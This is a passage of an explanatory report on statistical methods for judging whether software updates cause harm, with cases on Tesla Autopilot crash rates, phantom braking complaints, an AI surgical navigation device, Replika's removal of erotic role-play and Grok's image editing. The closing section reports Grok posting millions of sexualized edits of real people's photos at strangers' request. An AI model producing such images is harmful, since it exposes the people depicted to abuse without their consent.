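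A control group could have revealed a general rise or fall in crashes. Tesla had sold Model S and Model X cars from the same years without Autopilot, and NHTSA could have checked whether their crash rate changed over the same months, but it had asked Tesla only about cars with Autopilot. The comparison would not have been perfect, because owners who didn't pay for Autopilot may have driven differently. Sometimes the rollout of an update creates a better control group by itself.

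The rate after Autosteer was installed also differed widely between two groups of cars, and the difference is unexplained. It was 1.21 per million miles for the 5,714 cars with complete mileage but only 0.59 for cars with just the later reading. The 5,714 cars were evidently not typical of the rest, so a result for them may not hold for the whole fleet.

The evidence supports neither NHTSA's fall nor a confident claim that Autosteer caused crashes.

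### The 641-day wait

Nobody outside NHTSA and Tesla could have found the mileage problem from the published report. Quality Control Systems Corp. requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act in February 2017 and sued in June. In July it learned that NHTSA had refused the request, saying disclosure would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". The government released the data in November 2018, 641 days after the request, after a court ruled against NHTSA's position.

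By then the figure had circulated for nearly two years. Insurance Journal reports that Tesla cited it in public statements in 2018, including one after a driver using Autopilot died in California. That May, NHTSA described its own comparison as "cursory" and said it had not assessed how well Autosteer worked. After the reanalysis appeared, Tesla replied that the data covered only about 1 percent of the miles its cars had by then driven on Autopilot. This is a fair reason not to apply the result to later versions, but it does not make the original claim valid. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, thought an overworked agency had made a rough calculation that took on more importance than anyone intended.

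Tesla also began publishing its own crash rates. For the last quarter of 2018, it reported one crash per 2.9 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.6 million miles with it off. These figures compare different kinds of driving. Tesla designed Autosteer for highways with a central divider, and Moore (2025) notes in *ADAS and Automated Driving* that interstate highways are among the safest roads. A driver who uses Autopilot on the highway and switches it off in town will have fewer crashes per mile with it on, even if Autopilot has no effect on safety.

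### Crashes missing from the count

Crash counts can be incomplete too. Tesla learns of many crashes from data that its cars send over the mobile network. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from a later NHTSA investigation of Autopilot, describes the gaps in this data. To send it, a car needs a signal and an antenna that still works after the crash. Even then, Tesla mostly receives data only when the crash sets off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or the device that lifts the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. Airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA also found crashes on Autopilot that the cars had not reported to Tesla.

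Missing crashes do not necessarily spoil a before/after comparison. If Tesla had learned of 60 percent of crashes both before and after an update, both rates would be too low, but their ratio would be correct. The danger is a change in the share that the company detects:

apparent ratio = true ratio × (share detected after / share detected before)

If the share of crashes that a company records rose from 60 to 90 percent while the true crash rate stayed the same, the rate would appear to rise by half. This can happen when a company improves its crash detection in the same months as it updates its driving software. Tesla said in 2018 that it had introduced a completely new stream of crash data, and Quality Control Systems Corp. took this to suggest that Tesla's earlier data had been less complete. Complaints and other voluntary reports have the same weakness, often more severely.

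A narrow definition of harm can also hide a change. If an update caused more minor collisions in car parks and slightly fewer serious crashes on motorways, the number of airbag deployments would fall while the total number of crashes rose.

NHTSA examined individual crashes rather than simply comparing Tesla's numbers with other carmakers', because those carmakers learned of crashes mostly from customers' claims. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed EA22002, covers 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. The agency set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Another 145 involved a loss of grip, often on wet roads, and in 111 the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident.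 At least 13 of the crashes were fatal.

In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes for which NHTSA could determine how long the hazard had been visible, it was visible for at least five seconds. Such evidence persuaded NHTSA that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software fix. NHTSA did not need to know whether crashes had become more frequent, because the alleged defect was present in every version of Autopilot.

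### Did the remedy work?

Investigators need before/after rates again to tell whether a remedy has reduced the harm. NHTSA opened a follow-up query, RQ24009, on the day it closed EA22002. The opening notice, also titled *ODI Resume* (NHTSA, 2024), lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. They fell into the same three categories as the earlier crashes, so the remedy had not eliminated the problem. But the crash rate could have fallen, risen or stayed the same, depending on how far the cars had driven.

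In *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA told Tesla to provide monthly mileage totals from January 2021 to the recall on 12 December 2023, divided into miles with and without Autopilot in use. For the period after the recall, NHTSA asked for weekly totals, with the Autopilot miles also divided by whether the car had the remedy. It also asked for the date each car installed the remedy. With these figures, investigators could compare cars with and without the remedy in the same week, which removes much of the effect of weather and season.

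The comparison had to cover the early weeks, when many cars still lacked the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars had received it by the end of 2025. The remaining cars, fewer than 24,000, had gone two years without installing the update and are probably unlike the rest.

Tesla had also made other changes that could affect the number of crashes. NHTSA lists separate updates meant to reduce aquaplaning crashes and high-speed crashes in turning lanes. Tesla had altered the sensitivity of one part of the remedy after releasing it, and many owners had to turn on another part themselves. A fall in crashes after December 2023 would not show which of these changes had worked.

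### Using other drivers' mistakes to measure exposure

Outside investigators often have police crash reports but no mileage data. A method called quasi-induced exposure uses crashes that the driver did not cause, commonly those in which the car was hit from behind, to estimate how much the car was on the road. If one group of cars travels twice as far as another on similar roads, other drivers should hit its cars from behind about twice as often.

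MITRE, which runs a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, checked the method using automatic emergency braking. This feature should prevent a car from hitting the vehicle in front, and should have much less effect on whether someone else hits it from behind. Cars with the feature had struck another vehicle from behind 6,104 times and been hit from behind themselves 25,925 times. For cars without it, the numbers were 5,213 and 10,502. The calculation is:

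(6,104 / 25,925) / (5,213 / 10,502) = 0.235 / 0.496 = 0.47

These counts, which don't include mileage, suggest that automatic braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by about 53 percent. After adjusting for differences in model year, state, calendar year and whether the car belonged to a fleet, MITRE estimated a reduction of 48 percent, with an interval of 44 to 51 percent. When it used mileage for the same cars, it estimated 50 percent, with an interval of 47 to 53 percent. The two intervals overlap substantially.

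Quasi-induced exposure assumes that the safety feature does not affect the crashes used to measure exposure. MITRE could test this because it had mileage data, and found that cars with automatic braking were hit from behind about 6 percent less often per mile. The interval for that estimate ran from 1 to 10 percent, so the assumption was probably not quite true. The method would treat this drop as less driving and slightly underestimate the benefit.

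When MITRE analysed individual cars rather than combined groups, the interval around the 6 percent figure widened to between −3 and 14 percent, which includes zero. Many cars never crash and drivers differ in ways the data don't record, so crash counts vary more than simple formulas allow for. The intervals calculated above for Autosteer are probably too narrow for the same reason.

Investigators who use certain crashes to measure exposure, meaning how much a car is driven, need to choose crashes that the suspected fault could not have caused. Suppose that new software makes a car brake suddenly for no reason, so that more drivers run into the back of it. An investigator who used those collisions to measure exposure would conclude that the car had been driven more. The rates of all its other crashes would then appear to fall, and the faulty update would look like an improvement.

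Investigators also need to know which software version each car was running. MITRE's data record the equipment fitted at the factory, but not whether a driver had switched it off, so investigators would need more detailed records to compare two versions with MITRE's method.

### What insurers found

Insurance claims filed after crashes are another independent source. They don't depend on the car sending a signal, and they can include damage too minor to set off an airbag. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, analyses claims from many insurers. It usually measures exposure in insured vehicle years, where one vehicle insured for a year counts as one. This figure is easy to obtain, but a rise in claims per insured vehicle year could mean either that driving became more dangerous or that people drove more.

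IIHS reported an HLDI study that compared Model S cars from 2014 to 2016 that had Tesla's driver-assistance hardware with cars from 2012 to 2014 that lacked it. The newer cars had 11 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles and 21 percent fewer for injuries to people outside the car. But claims under two kinds of insurance that cover injuries to the car's own occupants were 29 and 39 percent higher. HLDI could not explain these increases. The technology could therefore look safer or more dangerous depending on which type of claim was reported.

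These results cover all the features together, but HLDI also compared claims before and after Tesla enabled Autopilot. According to Quality Control Systems Corp., HLDI found 13 percent fewer collision claims, which pay for damage to the driver's own car, and no statistically significant effect on the other four types of claim. One significant result out of five is fairly weak evidence, since testing more types of claim makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. Matt Moore, then HLDI's senior vice president, told Electrek (2018) that the institute needed more data to understand Autopilot's effect.

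Later statements from the insurers' researchers have been less favourable to such systems. In Cyprus Mail's *Tesla, rivals get low marks for automated driving technology* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey said that vehicles with the systems had no fewer insurance claims than vehicles without them. He contrasted this with automatic emergency braking, which the institute credits with halving rear-end crashes, a figure that agrees well with MITRE's results from police reports and mileage.

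Automatic braking has a large effect on one common type of crash, which makes it relatively easy to measure. Systems that steer and control speed on motorways are harder to assess. Moore estimates that a system limited to interstate highways could have addressed only 6 percent of US crashes and 7 percent of road deaths in 2022. Even if it had prevented half of those crashes, the total would have fallen by 3 percent. To distinguish a 3 percent fall from no change using the formula above, an investigator would need more than 8,000 crashes in each period. NHTSA had 278 airbag deployments across both periods. Given these figures, a 40 percent fall in all airbag crashes looks surprisingly large for a lane-keeping feature, although some Tesla drivers also used Autosteer on other roads.

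Researchers can get a clearer signal by counting only the crashes a system is supposed to prevent, on the roads where drivers are supposed to use it. In results Moore presented for Nissan and BMW, cars with partial automation had fewer lane-departure crashes on limited-access highways, but also on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Since these systems are meant mainly for highways, the reduction on slow roads suggests that something else about the cars or their drivers caused at least part of the difference. Other equipment could similarly explain a difference in rear-end crashes among the BMWs, because models with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, also had automatic braking that worked at all speeds, while automatic braking on the other models worked only up to 35 mph.

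## Can complaints and injury reports stand in for a measured rate?

Often nobody outside the company has mileage figures or insurance claims for a product, and complaints are the only public data. US car owners can file a complaint on NHTSA's website by describing the problem and giving the vehicle's identification number. NHTSA does not verify what they write. For medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain injuries and malfunctions to it, and doctors and patients can report them voluntarily.

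The number of reports depends on more than how dangerous the product is:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

An investigator sees only the total number of reports. If use doubles after an update, and a news story triples the share of faults that users report, reports will rise sixfold even though the product is no more dangerous than before. Reporting bias is a change in the number of reports that does not reflect a change in the number of incidents. Because of it, regulators treat a jump in reports as a signal, or reason to investigate, rather than as a rate.

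### Phantom braking

According to The Washington Post's *Tesla drivers report a surge in 'phantom braking'* (February 2022), owners filed 107 complaints in three months about cars braking for hazards that weren't there, compared with 34 in the preceding 22 months. The average rose from about 1.5 complaints a month to about 36.

Tesla had made two changes that might explain the rise in complaints. From May 2021 it stopped fitting radar to Model 3 and Model Y cars built in North America, so their driver assistance relied on cameras. On 23 October it released software version 2021.36.5.2, which made some cars brake for no reason, and three days later it decided on a recall. Gilboy (2022), in *NHTSA Reviewing Tesla Phantom Braking After Complaint Count Spikes*, set out the Post's monthly counts and argued that the software, probably the October release, was the more likely cause because complaints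 rose long after Tesla removed radar.

| Period | Complaints | Events |
|---|---|---|
| April to September 2021 | At most 5 a month | Tesla begins building cars without radar (May) |
| October 2021 | 13 | Faulty release (23 October), recall decision (26 October) |
| November 2021 | 51 | All recalled cars have the fix by 12 November |
| December 2021 | 32 | |
| January 2022 | 24 | |
| First half of February 2022 | About 250 | The Post's article (2 February) |

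The removal of radar explains these counts poorly. Tesla delivered more cars without radar every month, so if those cars braked wrongly more often, complaints should have kept rising from the summer onwards. Instead, they stayed low until September, jumped in November and then fell by more than half.

The October release can't have caused most of the complaints, although its date fits the jump. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), it affected only 11,728 cars, all in a test programme for the company's Full Self-Driving software. The fault arose when one of two computer chips came out of a low-power mode. The car could then misjudge another vehicle's speed and trigger its own automatic emergency braking. Tesla received 39 customer reports within two days. It switched off the feature or restored older software on affected cars, and began sending out a fix on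 25 October. The release therefore can't explain braking in cars outside the programme, or in any car in December.

The symptoms differed too. The October fault triggered a chime and an on-screen warning, as emergency braking does. Most of the complaints NHTSA later investigated were about cars slowing without warning while on cruise control.

News of the recall explains the timing better than either change does. In NHTSA's *2021 Tesla Model 3 Complaint* (2021), filed on 2 November, an owner who had noticed the recall but did not use Full Self-Driving wrote that the car had braked for no reason "since day one" and that a workshop had looked at it a couple of times. So the fault was older than the October release, but the owner reported it to NHTSA only after hearing of the recall. One complaint isn't enough to tell how many others were prompted by the same news.

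NHTSA's form also asks for the incident date, so investigators can reduce this kind of bias by counting complaints by that date rather than by the filing date. This owner gave 1 October, three weeks before the faulty release. But the correction is incomplete, because an owner whose car has braked wrongly for months can enter only one date.

The effect of publicity is even clearer in February. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla ‘phantom braking’ issue is focus of federal safety probe* reports that NHTSA received about 250 complaints in the two weeks after the Post's article. That is about 125 a week, compared with eight a week over the previous three months. Nobody has suggested that phantom braking itself increased fifteenfold, and Tesla released an update that month meant to reduce it. Electrek (2022) points out that the Post's article was very similar to an earlier one but circulated more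 widely.

Even so, there is evidence that the cars braked without cause. Tesla reviewed video from its cars and judged that 148 clips showed slowdowns for no valid reason, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024). The removal of radar may still explain the braking, even if publicity can explain why owners complained in November and February. One owner told the Post that his 2017 Model X had very rarely braked without cause, but his 2021 Model Y, which relied on cameras, did so every day.

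### 25,900 reports and no rate

NHTSA opened an investigation, PE22-002, on 16 February 2022, citing 354 complaints about Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. By 4 May, NHTSA (2022) had 758. When NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026, the total was 1,182. (The closing document puts the number at the opening at 314, without explaining the difference.)

Tesla held 25,731 reports, far more than NHTSA. After NHTSA combined the two sets and removed duplicates, the total was 25,900. Fewer than 5 percent of these known reports had gone to NHTSA. When the share is that small, a modest change in owners' habits can greatly change the public count. If one in fifty owners who complained to Tesla also wrote to NHTSA, and a news story raised that to one in ten, NHTSA would receive five times as many reports even if the cars hadn't changed.

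Tesla's larger figure can count the same braking event twice, because NHTSA had told the company to count a customer's complaint and a technician's report about the same incident separately. The closing document lists 3,547 individual vehicles, or about seven reports per vehicle. Those vehicles are about 0.5 percent of the 695,000 cars under investigation, though many drivers who experienced phantom braking may never have reported it.

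NHTSA had asked for the data it needed to calculate a proper rate. In a May 2022 letter, it requested the miles each car had driven with the system on and the software version running at the time of each incident. In a May 2024 draft, it also asked for a chart of every release date against the cumulative number of affected cars (NHTSA, 2024). The closing document gives no rate for any version.

NHTSA could also have tested the radar explanation by comparing reports per car, in the same month, from 2021 cars built with and without radar. Some left the factory with radar before May, while later ones had none, and NHTSA had asked for each car's date of manufacture. Publicity would have distorted this comparison less, because owners in both groups would have seen much the same news. If Tesla later disabled the radar in the older cars, the comparison would work only up to that point. NHTSA published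 no such comparison. It concluded only that Tesla's data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with" the switch to cameras in mid-2021, and that complaints to the agency had coincided with the recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage.

NHTSA named two software updates aimed at the problem, 2022.4.5.1 (released in February 2022) and 2022.4.5.17 (released in March). It also noted that reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. These figures are weak evidence that the updates helped, though they may well have. NHTSA gave no annual figures for 2022 and 2023, when a fall caused by the updates should have begun. Its own complaint total more than doubled between mid-February and early May 2022, when Tesla released both updates, although some of those complaints must describe earlier events.

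Reports can also fall when the causes of an earlier rise reverse. Press coverage fades, and owners who got no answer the first time stop complaining. Some stop using the feature. One Model Y owner told the Post that he had given up cruise control on his monthly drives to Philadelphia after about eight sudden slowdowns. If many drivers did this, reports would fall because cars spent fewer miles on cruise control, even if the software braked wrongly just as often per mile.

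NHTSA closed the case because the danger seemed low, without determining which change had caused the braking. At highway speeds, cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. They stayed in their lanes, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions among the 25,900 reports. The absence of collisions is better evidence than the rise and fall in complaints, because a driver with a damaged car has a strong reason to report it.

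The range of speeds is wide, though. A car that loses 10 mph in three seconds is slowing gently, while one that loses 20 mph in one second is braking almost as hard as it can. NHTSA had asked Tesla for the peak deceleration in each of the 148 clips but did not publish the figures. It also stated that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

Reports were more useful after the faulty October release because Tesla knew which cars had the release and when they got it, and complaints arrived within hours. The 39 reports were enough to alert Tesla to a problem, but Tesla established the cause by reproducing the fault on demand and confirming that it disappeared with the new software.

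### A surgical device gains machine learning

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where the tips of their instruments are during sinus surgery. In 2021 its supplier, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the device. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found that the FDA received eight reports about the device in roughly its first three years, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after the announcement. The later reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025, including leaks of spinal fluid, a punctured skull base and two strokes.

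Reports rose from eight in three years to 100 in about four, or from just under three a year to 25, a roughly ninefold increase. Chance can't explain a difference that large, but more use and more reporting could. If surgeons performed four times as many operations with TruDi each year, and hospitals became twice as likely to report a problem, reports would rise eightfold with no change in the risk per operation. Those multiples are hypothetical, because neither the number of operations nor the number of devices in use is public. Without those numbers, nobody can tell whether the risk to a patient rose ninefold, stayed the same or fell.

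Injury reports don't establish whether the AI function was on during the operation. The FDA warns that device reports often lack detail, that it may receive several for one incident, and that the reports alone are not enough to assign blame. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Only about 115 of them mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming.

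Closer examination can also change what a report appears to show. At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic's AI-based heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic concluded from its own review that the device had missed only one, and that some of the other reports involved problems with displaying data. The company declined to explain fully what had gone wrong each time.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, denies any link between TruDi's AI and the injuries. It told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi in operations where something went wrong. Device reports can't prove more than that, but this limit isn't evidence that the AI was safe. Integra is far better placed than outsiders to count operations, yet it has not published an injury rate that would support its position.

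### Was the recalled fault in the AI?

In September 2023 Acclarent recalled version 2.3.1 of TruDi's software. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) describes a fault that showed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place on the surgeon's screen. This could lead to a spinal fluid leak or damage to the patient's sight or the base of the skull. The recall covered 141 units, and the FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change". So a change to TruDi's software created the kind of hazard that many of the injury reports describe.

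But the recall notice doesn't mention AI, and the way the device works suggests that the fault lay elsewhere. According to the January 2020 FDA clearance cited in the recall, which Innolitics has republished, TruDi locates an instrument by magnetism. A pad generates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and the software uses this current to calculate the tip's position. The recalled curette has such a sensor. The machine-learning software instead identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and plans the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon selects.

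A wrongly displayed instrument tip therefore looks more like a tracking or display error than a failure of the AI. This is an inference from the design, since the FDA did not publish the details of the software change. The AI may still have contributed to the events in the other reports. Even a system that tracked the instrument perfectly could mislead a surgeon by misidentifying the anatomy or planning a path too close to an artery.

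Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, alleging damage to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, during operations that used a balloon to widen a sinus opening. The operations took place in June 2022 and May 2023. One patient alleges that the product was arguably safer before Acclarent added AI, and the other alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Both cases were ongoing when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026.

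The two strokes together are weaker evidence than they might seem, because the same surgeon performed both operations and the cases can't separate the device's contribution from the surgeon's technique. The recall doesn't obviously support the patients' claims, because it concerned a curette, not a balloon. Court orders keep some key records confidential, and Reuters could not verify the allegations.

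Investigators may also have few records of the operations to work from. The FDA cleared version 3 of TruDi in July 2023, after both operations. A comparison in Innolitics's copy of the clearance shows that version 3 could archive patient data and version 2 could not. If the hospitals saved nothing by other means, investigators can't check what the surgeon saw on the screen.

### Comparing shares instead of counts

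Drug safety specialists are often short of exposure data too, and one of their methods, the proportional reporting ratio, works without it. The ratio compares the kinds of problem people report about a product with the kinds they report about similar products.

Suppose a regulator has these reports about an invented surgical navigation system, which has just received an update, and about its rivals:

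| | Wrong instrument position | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated system | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Rival systems | 40 | 360 | 400 |

Wrong positions account for 30 percent of the reports on the updated system and 10 percent of those on its rivals:

proportional reporting ratio = (30 / 100) / (40 / 400) = 0.30 / 0.10 = 3

Analysts often treat a ratio of 2 or more, based on at least three reports, as a signal worth following up. It does not mean that wrong positions are three times as likely in an operation with the updated system. The next table keeps the rivals' figures fixed and shows how the ratio responds to different events:

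| What happens | Wrong position | Other problems | Share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 70 | 30% | 3.0 |
| Surgeons use the system twice as often | 60 | 140 | 30% | 3.0 |
| The system causes every kind of harm twice as often | 60 | 140 | 30% | 3.0 |
| A news story triples reports of wrong positions | 90 | 70 | 56% | 5.6 |
| The company fixes an unrelated fault | 30 | 20 | 60% | 6.0 |

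The ratio corrects for growth in use, because extra operations add reports of every kind in the same proportions. It would also correct for a general increase in reporting, such as one caused by a new hospital rule. But the ratio also stays the same if a change makes the system equally worse in every respect. And it can double when the company fixes a different problem, even though wrong positions are no more common.

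News coverage of one particular fault is the hardest problem for the method, as happened with Tesla. The Post found that 107 of 189 recent complaints about a group of Tesla models, or 57 percent, concerned phantom braking. Calculating a ratio would also require the share of phantom braking complaints for comparable cars. Even then the ratio would be too high, because the coverage prompted people to complain about phantom braking but not about other faults.

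Complaints about a new car are also skewed toward problems present from the start, because the car has had little time to develop rust or worn suspension. Owners of the 2022 Model 3, which Tesla built after dropping radar, had filed 22 complaints when the car was only a few months old, and 20 of them (91 percent) were about braking. A comparison with other cars of the same age would test the camera-only system more fairly than that share alone. Where independent cameras exist, they give a steadier count than complaints, because they record an event whether or not anyone reports it.

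For TruDi, the natural comparison is between reports from before and after the AI was added, but the FDA had only eight earlier reports, so a single report could reverse the result. Suppose 60 of the 100 later reports concerned wrong positions. If four of the eight earlier reports did too, the ratio of the later share to the earlier share would be 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2, a slight increase. If five did, it would be 0.60 / 0.625 = 0.96, a slight decrease.

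## When does a rollout or withdrawal work as an experiment?

A rollout or withdrawal can work as a natural experiment when some users or places get a change and comparable ones don't, for reasons unrelated to their risk of harm. For example, a company may send an update to one region weeks before another, or a regulator may force it to withdraw a feature on a particular day. Investigators of a software change almost never get a controlled experiment, in which chance decides who receives the change. But they can learn more from a natural experiment than from complaint totals or a plain before/after comparison, as long as they check that these conditions hold.

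### Was harm already rising?

Suppose a product causes 10, 11, 12 and 13 injuries per million uses in the four months before an update, and 14, 15, 16 and 17 in the four months after. The rate rises by one a month throughout, so the increase in the average from 11.5 to 15.5 doesn't show that the update caused harm.

An interrupted time series avoids this mistake. Investigators fit a line to the months before the update, extend it past the update and compare it with what happened. In its simplest form:

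rate in month t = starting level + trend × t + jump + extra trend × months since the update

The last two terms apply only after the update, and in the example both are zero. If the later rates had been 20, 21, 22 and 23, the jump would be 6, because the old trend predicted 14 for the first month.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the update. Nobody can observe that, but investigators can test the method on a date when nothing happened. If they find a similar jump on that date, the jump at the update is weak evidence that the update caused it. They can also look for the jump in a series that the update could not have affected.

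In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied the design to AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners. They listed 30 times a company changed or ended such a service. For 19 of these changes, they analysed a total of about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. To account for wider shifts in mood, they included the same measures from Reddit communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal feeling rose immediately after the changes.

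Do and colleagues included a change only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction or users had lost the companion completely. Their average therefore doesn't describe changes to companions in general.

### Replika without erotic role-play

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) studied a single change more closely. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, a US companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. In response, Replika removed erotic role-play for users worldwide, without warning. Companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". Because an outside authority had triggered the change, its timing was probably unrelated to how users were feeling beforehand.

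The researchers collected 12,793 posts from Reddit communities about Replika and split them at 3 February:

| | 1 January to 2 February | 3 to 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93.1 | 373.9 |
| Negative posts per day | 22.9 | 140.9 |
| Positive posts per day | 24.0 | 60.1 |
| Posts mentioning mental-health problems | 4 of 3,072 (0.13%) | 63 of 9,721 (0.65%) |

Negative posts rose sixfold while total posts rose fourfold, so the negative share grew from about 25 to 38 percent. That share is a better guide to the change in mood.

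The share of posts mentioning mental-health problems rose fivefold, but there were only four such posts in the baseline. The formula used earlier for crash rates gives an interval of 1.8 to 13.7 for that ratio. This interval is too narrow because the formula treats the posts as independent, even though 3,784 users wrote all 12,793 of them.

The researchers found these posts by searching for phrases such as "I feel alone", which is a crude measure. They also read 100 posts related to serious effects such as depression. Only 34 explicitly described mental-health struggles, but 32 of the 100 blamed changes in Replika for them. Such statements help connect the distress to the change, which daily totals can't do alone.

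In the same weeks, Replika also tightened its age checks and may have adjusted its filters several more times. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines during this period too, which might have prompted more people to write about their mental health. De Freitas and colleagues accept that this part of their work cannot establish causation.

They therefore also ran a randomised experiment, in which 320 users of AI companions imagined an update. Among participants who could not go back to the old version, those told that their companion had turned cold scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, compared with 8 for those told that nothing had changed. Random assignment controls for the confounders, but the participants were predicting how they would feel about an update that never happened.

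### Comparing two changes

De Freitas and colleagues checked whether Replika users are gloomier every February by comparing 2023 with the same weeks of 2022. Averaged over days, the negative share rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by 1 point in 2022, so the difference between the two changes was 12 points.

This is a difference-in-differences, in which investigators take the change in a group that got the update and subtract the change in a group that didn't. Using 2022 as the comparison removes the effect of the season but not the effect of anything else specific to February 2023. Users who still had the old Replika in those same weeks would have made a better comparison, but Replika had removed the feature everywhere.

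Companies often provide such a group when they release software in stages, as Waymo did with a fix for its robotaxis. Suppose a carmaker sends new driving software to one state on 1 November and to a neighbouring state on 1 December. These are the collisions per million miles:

| | October | November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State updated on 1 November | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| State updated on 1 December | 10 | 12 | +2 |

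Collisions also rose in the state that was still waiting, perhaps because the evenings were getting darker. If the first state would have had the same rise anyway, the update's effect is

(16 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 4 collisions per million miles

and not the 6 that a before/after comparison suggests.

The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two states' rates would have moved together without the update. Investigators can check whether the rates moved together from, say, April to October. They can also check whether the second state's rate jumps in December, once its cars have the update, as it should if the update caused the harm.

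Including the second state makes the estimate fairer but less precise. With ten million miles driven in each state each month, collisions rise from 100 to 160 in the first state and from 100 to 120 in the second. A before/after comparison in the first state alone gives a ratio of 1.6, with an interval of 1.25 to 2.05. Dividing that ratio by the second state's 1.2 gives 1.33, and with all four counts in the formula, the interval widens to 0.93 to 1.92. Even with 480 collisions, the interval includes 1, which means no effect. Investigators with a few dozen incidents will rarely get a clear answer this way.

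### When the keenest drivers go first

Now suppose that drivers choose when to install the update, and that it has no effect on safety. The most eager drivers install it on the first day. They also drive more at night and have twice as many collisions per mile as the others.

| | October | November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed on 1 November | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Waited until December | 10 | 15 | +5 |

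Dark evenings raised both groups' collision rates by half, from 20 to 30 per million miles for early adopters and from 10 to 15 for the others. The difference-in-differences is 10 − 5 = 5, so an investigator would blame a harmless update for five collisions per million miles. The error arises because the same percentage increase adds more collisions to the early adopters' higher starting rate. Their higher rate would not matter if darkness had added the same number of collisions per million miles to both groups. Comparing ratios solves the problem here, since 30/20 and 15/10 are both 1.5.

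Ratios don't help if darkness is especially dangerous for people who drive at night. Suppose the early adopters' rate had risen from 20 to 36. Their ratio would be 1.8, compared with 1.5 for the others, and the update would seem to have raised collisions by 20 percent. The investigator then needs to look at the same drivers a year earlier, when nobody had the update. If the early adopters' rate also rose by 80 percent that November and the others' by 50 percent, the update probably isn't the reason for the difference.

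The groups must also stay fixed. If an investigator compares all the cars with an update to all those without it each week, riskier drivers will switch groups as they install it, and the drivers left without it will look safer and safer. The weekly mileage that NHTSA requested after Tesla's Autopilot recall could mislead investigators in this way unless they used the installation dates to keep the groups fixed.

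### Taking the change away

If a change caused harm, the harm should recede when the company withdraws the change. A reversal design tests whether it does. OpenAI created an opportunity for such a test when it withdrew a GPT-4o update after four days. Replika created another on 24 March 2023, when it let people who had signed up before 1 February restore their old companions. Distress should then have eased more among those users than among newer ones. De Freitas and colleagues could not check this because their data ended in February.

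The design assumes that the harm stops soon after its cause does, and that nothing else reduces it at the same time. The second assumption is often doubtful because companies tend to withdraw a feature when harm and public anger peak, and an unusual peak often subsides on its own. The evidence is stronger if the harm falls only where the company withdrew the feature, or returns when the company restores it.

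### Grok's image editing

X's changes to Grok's image tools in the winter of 2025–26 offered a large-scale test. On 29 December, according to The Independent, X added a feature for altering real photos with Grok. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. On 31 December Elon Musk, whose company xAI owns X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. X limited Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January, depending on the source. On 14 January it announced that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing.

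The images were public, so outsiders could count them without relying on complaints. For the New York Times report *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted Grok's posts using data from an analytics company. They found 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December. They then ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand.

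The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) had already collected 20,000 images for AI Forensics, a European research group, classified them with Google's Gemini model and checked 100 by hand. AI Forensics repeated this in mid-January and published the result in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) studied 50,041 conversations from February and March in which Grok had produced an image.

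| Source | Period | What it counted | Share |
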